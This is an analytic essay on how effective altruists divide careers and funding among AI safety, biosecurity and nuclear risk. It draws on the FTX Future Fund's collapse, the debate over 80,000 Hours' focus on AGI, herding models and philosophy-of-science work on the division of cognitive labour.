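The break-even formula includes only the specialist's own output. If she also supervises others, her old field may lose their work as well. In the earlier laboratory example, a senior researcher did 3 units of good a year directly and enabled four juniors to do another 4. If nobody can replace her, her old field loses 7 units a year when she leaves. With T = 5 and s = 1.5, the AI job would have to be worth 3.3 times her direct output, rather than 1.43 times. But if a successor could do 80% of everything she did, including the supervision, the figure would fall to 0.67, and moving could be right even if she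 did less good in AI than she had done directly in her old job.

Replacements are easier to find in some jobs than in others. Nuclear policy has more willing workers than money, so an ordinary research post may have a good successor waiting, provided that the funder keeps paying for it. An expert with 20 years of contacts in Moscow or Beijing has no such successor. Losing one of the ten or so people who work full-time on preventing mirror life would remove a tenth of that field. (A full comparison would also ask who would take the AI post otherwise, which is the question of comparative advantage.)

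Going back can be hard too. After a few years away, the specialist's clearance may have lapsed, her contacts may have changed jobs and her old employer may have filled her post. Suppose that she has five useful years left and an even chance of succeeding in AI, and that she spends 18 months finding out, during which she produces nothing of value. If returning would take another six months, a successful move would have to be worth twice as much per year as her old job to justify trying. If she couldn't return at all, it would have to be worth 2.9 times as much. A year's unpaid leave from her employer can therefore justify a move that would otherwise be too risky.

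### When the money disappears

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund showed that funding for a career change can disappear quickly. The fund started in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). On 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments.

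Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, and left the next day. Under American bankruptcy law, people who had already received their money could be required to return it if it was paid within 90 days before the filing. A lawyer told Reuters that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him.

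Nobody knows how many people had changed careers because of the FTX fund. *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* estimates that 200 to 800 people in effective altruism "lost big", but it gives no source and includes people who suffered only embarrassment. Open Philanthropy invited biosecurity and AI risk grantees who had lost their funding to apply for replacement grants, but it guaranteed nothing and judged them by its usual standards.

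FTX's failure involved fraud, and nothing similar is known about today's main funders, but a fall in share prices or a change of strategy can harm a person's career just as much. Much of the expected new money for AI safety depends on Anthropic's share price and on pledges that its founders can withdraw. Grant length also matters, because in the 18-month switch described above, a specialist with one year of funding would run out of money just as she finished her fellowship, before doing any useful work in AI. She should want a signed agreement for at least two or three years, or enough savings to cover the gap.

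### Should specialists do their best work where they are?

*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), by Niel Bowerman, set off a public argument about people who had already specialised in other risks. A reader called Rockwell objected in the comments that if transformative AI was just five years away, the world needed people who had spent their careers on nuclear risk to do their most effective work right now, whether or not they accepted that timeline. Rockwell added that it also needed biosecurity experts to build strong defences against accidental and deliberate pandemics, even if they saw no link between their work and AI.

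Cody Fenwick replied for 80,000 Hours that the two sides mostly agreed. He said that nuclear and biological risks remained very important and that the organisation had recently updated its material on both. It would judge work by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?", so nuclear or biosecurity work that made the transition to AGI safer would still count. He added that specialists in those fields should recognise how short timelines could affect their work. But 80,000 Hours thought it would do the most good by focusing its own next efforts on AI.

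Much of the disagreement disappears when experienced specialists are considered separately from people choosing a first career. Rockwell was defending work by people who were already trained, and the break-even calculation supports that defence when moving to AI offers only a modest gain. A student, by contrast, must spend years training whichever field she enters. If AGI is five years away, a student who starts training in nuclear policy may have little time left to use that training.

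Rockwell's argument is weaker as a general rule, because a five-year timeline also makes AI work more urgent. A specialist who could do four times as much good in AI should not stay in her field merely because switching would take 18 months. Fenwick's reply is also incomplete, because he didn't say how a specialist should weigh the loss to her old field, although 80,000 Hours had just acknowledged that its change of strategy would leave other areas more neglected.

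### Two specialists

A hypothetical arms control analyst, aged 35, has spent six years in a foreign ministry and four at a think tank. Her grant runs for another two years, and several good applicants would like her post. An AI governance institute offers her a three-year contract to design ways of verifying an international agreement on AI, and says it would otherwise leave the post empty. She would keep her occupation and many of her contacts, so she might lose six months by switching.

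The arms control specialist should probably move. With five useful years left, she would need to do 1.11 times as much good in AI as in her old job for the move to break even. That threshold falls to 0.22 if her successor would do 80% as much good in the old job as she would. It rises only to 0.5 if the institute's next choice for the AI job would also do half as much good there as she would, starting on the first day.

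Suppose a 50-year-old virologist leads one of the few groups working on mirror life and supervises four junior researchers who could not continue without her. She is thinking of retraining in technical AI safety, which would mean losing about three years of output. She knows nobody in the field and has no job offer.

She should probably stay in biosecurity. She has five useful years left, so an AI job would have to be 2.5 times as good as her own research to make up for the switch alone. Counting the juniors in the same proportions as before, it would have to be 5.8 times as good. Even on Snyder-Beattie's least favourable figure for biosecurity, an equally productive worker does only 3.4 times as much good in AI safety, and a newcomer with no background in machine learning would probably be less productive. If she wants to help with AI, she could spend two days a month testing whether new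 models give dangerous advice about pathogens, while her group continues its work.

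## Why do communities crowd into one cause, and how should they divide their labour?

Many people who want to do good with their careers get advice from 80,000 Hours. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that 59% of respondents to a 2024 survey of the effective altruism community named it as important for getting involved, more than named anything else. Its decision in March 2025 to concentrate on AGI could therefore redirect many careers at once.

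80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still covered many others. It narrowed its focus because it had come to think AGI by 2030 was plausible. About 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed in 2024 were about AI, and a staff member, replying to comments on Bowerman's announcement, expected to raise the share to about 80% over the next two years. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that other areas would become more neglected, and suggested that somebody else could start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

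Critics in the same discussion worried about who would now advise everyone else. One critic, who works full-time on AI, thought the case for any single cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to stake everything on it. This critic also cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they would not have got involved without its focus on their top cause. A student organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for career advice. Another reader preferred the change because they thought an adviser with strong views should state them openly.

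A third reader argued that at least one organisation should advise people across all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. Someone replied that there should also be a strong adviser on AI careers, and that perhaps only 80,000 Hours could become one quickly. On this view, the choice depends on which gap other organisations could fill sooner. Probably Good already advises people on a range of causes, but it has a much smaller audience.

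One proposal was that 80,000 Hours should commit in advance to conditions for returning to its broader work, such as AI investment falling below a stated sum or models missing a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it would look for signs that the strategy was failing, but it gave no figures and set a fairly high threshold for changing course. It has since revised its forecast and now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but it has kept the same strategy. That may be right, since AGI in 2033 would still be close, but without a published condition outsiders can't tell how much later AGI would have to be expected for the decision to change. The proposed conditions also don't cover crowding. A promise to resume research on other careers if AI safety jobs became much harder to get would address the argument from neglectedness more directly.

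### The dominance of one funder

AI safety philanthropy is even more concentrated than careers advice. According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the total in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. By the usual measure of market concentration, that is equivalent to about two equal-sized funders in 2025 and three in 2026.

Funders decide even less independently than these figures suggest. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions that Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. Smith expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for new donations from AI fortunes.

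Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, describes how dependence on one large funder affects the organisations it supports. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" One programme officer's decision can determine whether a group survives, and in many cases no other funder could take over if Coefficient Giving left. Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and a fund of his own, so he would benefit if donors spread their money more widely, as he acknowledges. But Coefficient Giving also says, against its own interest, that other funders can correct its blind spots. It is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some technical research while Coefficient Giving was slow to expand in that area.

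### How sensible people form a herd

People can crowd into one cause even if each of them reasons well and cares only about doing good. Two papers from 1992 explain how: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In an information cascade, people see others' choices but not the evidence behind them, and at some point it makes sense for each newcomer to copy those choices and ignore their own evidence.

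Suppose AI safety and biosecurity are, before any research, equally likely to be the better field for new recruits. Each recruit does private research, which points to the better field 60% of the time. The recruits then take turns choosing a field.

1. The first person's research points to AI safety, so she chooses it.
2. The second person's research also points to AI safety, so he chooses it too. (If it had pointed to biosecurity, the two findings would have cancelled out, and we assume that he would have trusted his own.)
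3. The third person's research points to biosecurity. But she can infer that the first two both found evidence for AI safety, which makes two findings against one. AI safety is still 60% likely to be better, so she chooses it.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen AI safety whatever she found, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

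A hundred people may end up in AI safety based on two findings that together make it only 69% likely to be the better field. In this model, a cascade leads people into the wrong field 31% of the time. If 101 people published their findings and then chose the field that most of the findings favoured, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

Cascades are also fragile. If the fiftieth person publishes a finding in favour of biosecurity, AI safety's lead in the evidence shrinks to one finding. The next person whose own research favours biosecurity then sees the evidence as tied and follows their own research, so the cascade ends.

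The standard model leaves out diminishing returns, which should reduce herding. Suppose that a recruit does 10 units of good in the better field and 5 in the other. The third person above would expect to do 8 units in AI safety and 7 in biosecurity. If crowding cut the marginal return in AI safety by more than an eighth, she would follow her own research and choose biosecurity. With logarithmic returns, a cut of that size would take growth of only about 14% in the field. But she has to notice the fall, which is hard in work on existential risk because nobody can easily see how much good the last recruit did.

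People in effective altruism publish much of their reasoning, so a pure cascade is unlikely. But shared advice can produce a similar result, because people who trust the same adviser inherit the same mistakes. If 100 people's errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the average of their opinions is only about as reliable as the average of three independent opinions.

Money and status give people reasons to join a popular cause, whatever the evidence for it. A graduate who privately favours biosecurity may choose AI safety because it offers more grants and better pay, and because most of her friends work in it. Others may then mistake her choice for a judgement about impact. Donations from AI companies' staff could strengthen this effect. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns of groupthink, because many nonprofits that monitor companies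 like Anthropic employ people who share a worldview with its staff. It expects groups that campaign to halt AI development to get little of the money. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) METR, which tests AI models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives to protect its independence.

### Is the movement into AI safety a herd?

People can crowd into a field because they are copying each other or because they have good reasons to be there, and it is hard to tell which from the number of people alone. Under Ord's risk estimates, the best share for AI safety of philanthropic money for AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk ranged from 75% with logarithmic returns to 95% with returns that diminish more slowly (η = 0.375). The actual share in 2026 is 87%.

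The amount of disagreement is more informative. If 100 people each followed research that was right 60% of the time, about 40 of them would choose the wrong field. So if 95 agree, either their evidence is much stronger or many of them are copying. Effective altruism as a whole doesn't have that much agreement. According to the critic who works on AI, most of its members don't name existential risk as their top cause. Agreement is probably greater among people who already work on existential risk, but they may also have studied it more closely.

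It also helps to know when people reached their view and what they knew at the time. People who chose AI safety in 2016 joined a field with little money and few jobs, so they can't have been following a crowd, but a recruit in 2026 might be. Someone who can explain what evidence would change their mind, and who found some of the evidence themselves, adds more to the case for AI safety than someone who mainly cites how many impressive people already work on it. A community could check this by asking members privately for their estimates and reasons before they discuss the question, then comparing those who had read the same sources with those who had not.

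A herd can still be right, as it is 69% of the time in the example. If many people followed others into AI safety, their number would be weak evidence for the cause, but the herding would not be evidence against it.

### Dividing labour in science

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem since Kitcher asked, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), how a community should divide its researchers among rival theories. His example is from chemistry, where Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen replaced the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher imagines that the evidence began to favour Lavoisier's theory around noon on 23 April 1787. If every chemist had worked on the better-supported theory, nearly all of them would have switched within a short time. The community would have done better if some had started on Lavoisier's theory earlier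 and some had stayed with phlogiston for a while.

Suppose ten chemists must choose between theory A, which has a 70% chance of being right, and theory B, which has a 30% chance. Exactly one theory is right, and each chemist working on it has an independent 30% chance of making the crucial discovery.

| Chemists on theory A | Chemists on theory B | Chance that somebody makes the discovery |
|---|---|---|
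| 10 | 0 | 68% |
| 8 | 2 | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 85% |

A chemist who only wants to work on the true theory will choose A, and so will all the others. But the community does best with four people on B, because the tenth person on A would mostly duplicate the work of the other nine.

Kitcher suggested that less noble motives, such as ambition, might help. Suppose the chemists working on the winning theory are all equally likely to collect a prize. With all ten on A, each has a 6.8% chance of winning it, but the first to move to B would have a 9% chance. A second would also gain by moving, but a third would not, so the chemists settle at eight on A and two on B, which is most of the way to the best split.

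In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens used this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. When a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, giving it little credit steers researchers towards a useful division of labour.

The models of Kitcher and Strevens assume that scientists know how many people are working on each approach and how likely it is to succeed. Weisberg and Muldoon argue in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that the models stop working well when these two assumptions are weakened slightly. If each of the ten chemists wrongly believes that the other nine will stay on A, all ten will move to B, and the chance of a discovery falls to 29%.

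*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) proposed a different model, in which scientists explore a map where each point is a research approach and its height is the significance of what they would learn there. Followers tend to go where others have had success, while mavericks avoid approaches that others have tried. A community of only followers did worse than one whose members ignored each other, and a community of only mavericks did much better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive.

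Later work weakened these conclusions. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors behind them and showed that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. Johanna Thoma (2015), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, found that mixing explorers with followers helps, but only if scientists can move to fairly different topics and know something about work unlike their own. Cause specialists often meet neither condition, since changing field can take years and many know little about the alternatives.

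Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) explains why a community should not agree too soon. Doctors in the model choose between two treatments, use the one they think is better and share their results. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead all of them to drop the better treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman's real example is stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and the idea took about 30 years to return. Communities avoid this mistake if information spreads more slowly or if some members are stubborn, but with both at once they may take far too long to agree. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, found that limiting communication helps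 only when the problem is hard, for instance because the treatments differ little and the doctors collect little data.

### Where choosing a cause is different

Work on AI and work on pandemics have separate goals, unlike rival scientific theories, which pursue the same goal, so that success with one makes the other unnecessary. Controlling AI would not stop an engineered virus, so the world needs both kinds of work to go well. The main reason to spread people between the two is that returns diminish in each. Uncertainty about which cause is better does not alone justify a split, because if returns were constant, everyone who wanted to do the most expected good should choose the field with the higher average estimate.

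Causes also provide much less feedback than medical treatments. A doctor soon learns whether a patient has recovered, but if no pandemic comes, nobody will know whether a biosecurity programme prevented one. Keeping a small group in biosecurity therefore teaches the community less about the value of the field than it would in Zollman's model. The better reason to keep the group is that experts take years to train, and the community may need them if it changes its mind about AI.

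The rewards differ as well. The first scientist to make progress on a neglected theory may become famous, whereas a person who leaves AI safety for nuclear policy may lose both pay and standing. People who care about total impact need such rewards less if they know the marginal return in each field. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science also influence how researchers divide their work. He stresses training and recruitment because established scientists are hard to move. This suggests that guiding students is an easier way to correct a bad split between causes than persuading virologists to become machine learning researchers or the reverse.

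### The crowding game

Someone who leaves a crowded field has to guess how many others are about to do the same. Suppose that 12 people can each work in AI safety or biosecurity. The first person in AI safety does 30 units of good, the second adds 15, and the nth adds 30 ÷ n. In biosecurity the nth person adds 10 ÷ n. The best split is nine in AI safety and three in biosecurity, because the ninth person in AI safety and the third in biosecurity each add about 3.3 units.

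All 12 start in AI safety. Each can see that the twelfth person there adds only 2.5 units, while the first person in biosecurity would add 10. The outcome depends on how they coordinate.

| What the 12 people do | In AI safety | In biosecurity | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 12 | 0 | 93 |
| They move one at a time and watch each other | 9 | 3 | 103 |
| Each moves with a probability of one in four | 9 on average | 3 on average | 102 on average |
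| Everyone moves, assuming that the others will stay | 0 | 12 | 31 |

Everyone in the last row reasoned correctly from what they could see. Each believed the others had AI covered, and because all of them acted on that belief, nobody worked on it. If they made the same mistake the following year, all 12 would move back to AI.

Moderate overcorrection does little harm, however. If six people move instead of three, the total is 98, which is still better than if nobody had moved. The group ends up worse off than at the start only if at least eight of the 12 move. A community badly crowded into one cause can therefore encourage people to leave without getting the numbers exactly right.

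Overcorrection is more likely in real careers, because people act on old information and take years to move into a field. About 2,200 people completed applications to MATS's summer 2026 programme. If one in ten of them switched to biosecurity because they had read that only about 160 people work full-time on existential risks from biology, the newcomers would outnumber the existing workforce. Many would then find that others had acted on the same figure, and that there were too few people to supervise them.

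### Ways to coordinate

The easiest remedy is to publish who works on what and who funds it. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates each funder's past and expected giving, so donors can look for gaps before they give. But its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only public grants. Headcounts and budgets also describe the past, and a thousand people may react to the same figure at once. In the crowding game, people reach the best split when they can see each other's moves as they happen. A public list of people who intend to change fields, or of grants that funders are about to make, would therefore help more than an annual count.

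A community could instead set itself a target, such as three people in AI safety for each one in biosecurity. This would prevent the worst overcorrection, but members would have to agree on the size of the risks and the shape of the returns curves. If one organisation sets the target and gets it wrong, everyone makes the same mistake. Members would also still have to decide who should move.

Several large funders with different views would reduce dependence on any one funder's judgement. Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, thought $1 billion in an independent foundation could plausibly be worth several times as much as $1 billion added to Open Philanthropy. A reader asked how that could be true unless Open Philanthropy was very inefficient. Todd replied that if the community had $20 billion to allocate, outside ideas that improved its decisions by 10% would be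 worth $2 billion. The reader answered that a foundation with $1 billion would spend only a small part of it each year, and that Open Philanthropy would leave some of its usual grants to the new foundation. Todd accepted that this would shrink the benefit. His estimate also depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is a guess.

Having more funders also makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded, because one funder's misjudgment is enough. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each funder independently has a 10% chance of approving a given harmful project and a 60% chance of approving a given good one.

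| Who has to approve | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 10% | 60% |
| Any one of five funders | 41% | 99% |
| At least two of five funders | 8% | 91% |

Five funders who each act alone let through four times as many harmful projects as a single funder. If a project needs two approvals, the community does better than with a single funder on both counts. Lewars similarly recommends a small number of large funders who share their assessments. They have to form their views separately first, because five funders who rely on the same adviser will mostly approve and reject the same projects. New funders would also compete for scarce grantmakers, sometimes fund the same thing twice and probably make worse grants at first.

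People can also choose a cause by fit. In the crowding game, the group reaches the best split if the quarter of its members best suited to biosecurity move there, and it gains further from their skill at the work. This needs less central planning than a target, and it keeps everyone from moving at once because the same news leads different people to different choices. But people have to judge their comparative advantage fairly well, and the threshold for moving has to change as the fields grow. Someone who can't tell whether they are in the best-suited quarter could still do well by choosing at random. In the example, giving everyone a one in four chance of moving leaves the group only about 1.5% below the best possible total.

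Individuals can use fit and published plans now, because the two work well together and require no agreement about values. Large donors have more reason to diversify the sources of funding, since one new foundation could reduce the concentration of AI safety funding more than many small gifts would.

### Should a small movement concentrate?

Some people think a small movement doesn't need to spread itself over many causes, because the rest of the world already does. Philanthropists gave roughly $9–15 billion to reducing climate risk in 2023. Coefficient Giving estimates that this was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. Governments spend billions of dollars a year on nuclear and biological threats. On this view, a group that controls a tiny share of total funding should put everything it has into the most underfunded field.

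The crowding game supports this reasoning. Suppose nine outsiders already work on AI safety and 27 on biosecurity. If all 12 members of the movement join AI safety, the last of them still adds 1.4 units, whereas a 28th person in biosecurity would add less than 0.4. The best split for all 48 people is 36 in AI safety and 12 in biosecurity, so AI safety will still have too few people even if the whole movement joins it.

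Concentration has practical advantages too. People in one field can train each other, share contacts and build on the same research. An organisation with a few dozen staff also has to choose what to learn. Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, said during the 2025 discussion that its website did not yet reflect how soon AGI might arrive or how many kinds of risk AI might bring, and that such a small team needed to focus its new work on changing that.

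The argument depends on two assumptions that don't always hold. The first is that outsiders do the same work as the movement would. This is true of much climate policy, but hardly anybody works on preventing mirror life. The second is that the movement is small. Coefficient Giving supplies over half of AI safety philanthropy and is a leading funder of work against catastrophic biological risks, so its decisions change the marginal return in both fields. It can't assume that somebody else would replace its funding if it left biosecurity.

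A careers adviser is in a different position because others can do the same job. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, said after the announcement that it would keep promoting the movement's general principles and expected to help fill some of the gaps. If it and Probably Good can reach the people whom 80,000 Hours no longer serves, the movement can have a specialist adviser on AI without pushing everyone into the same field. Otherwise, a student with a talent for biosecurity may never learn that more people are needed in that field.
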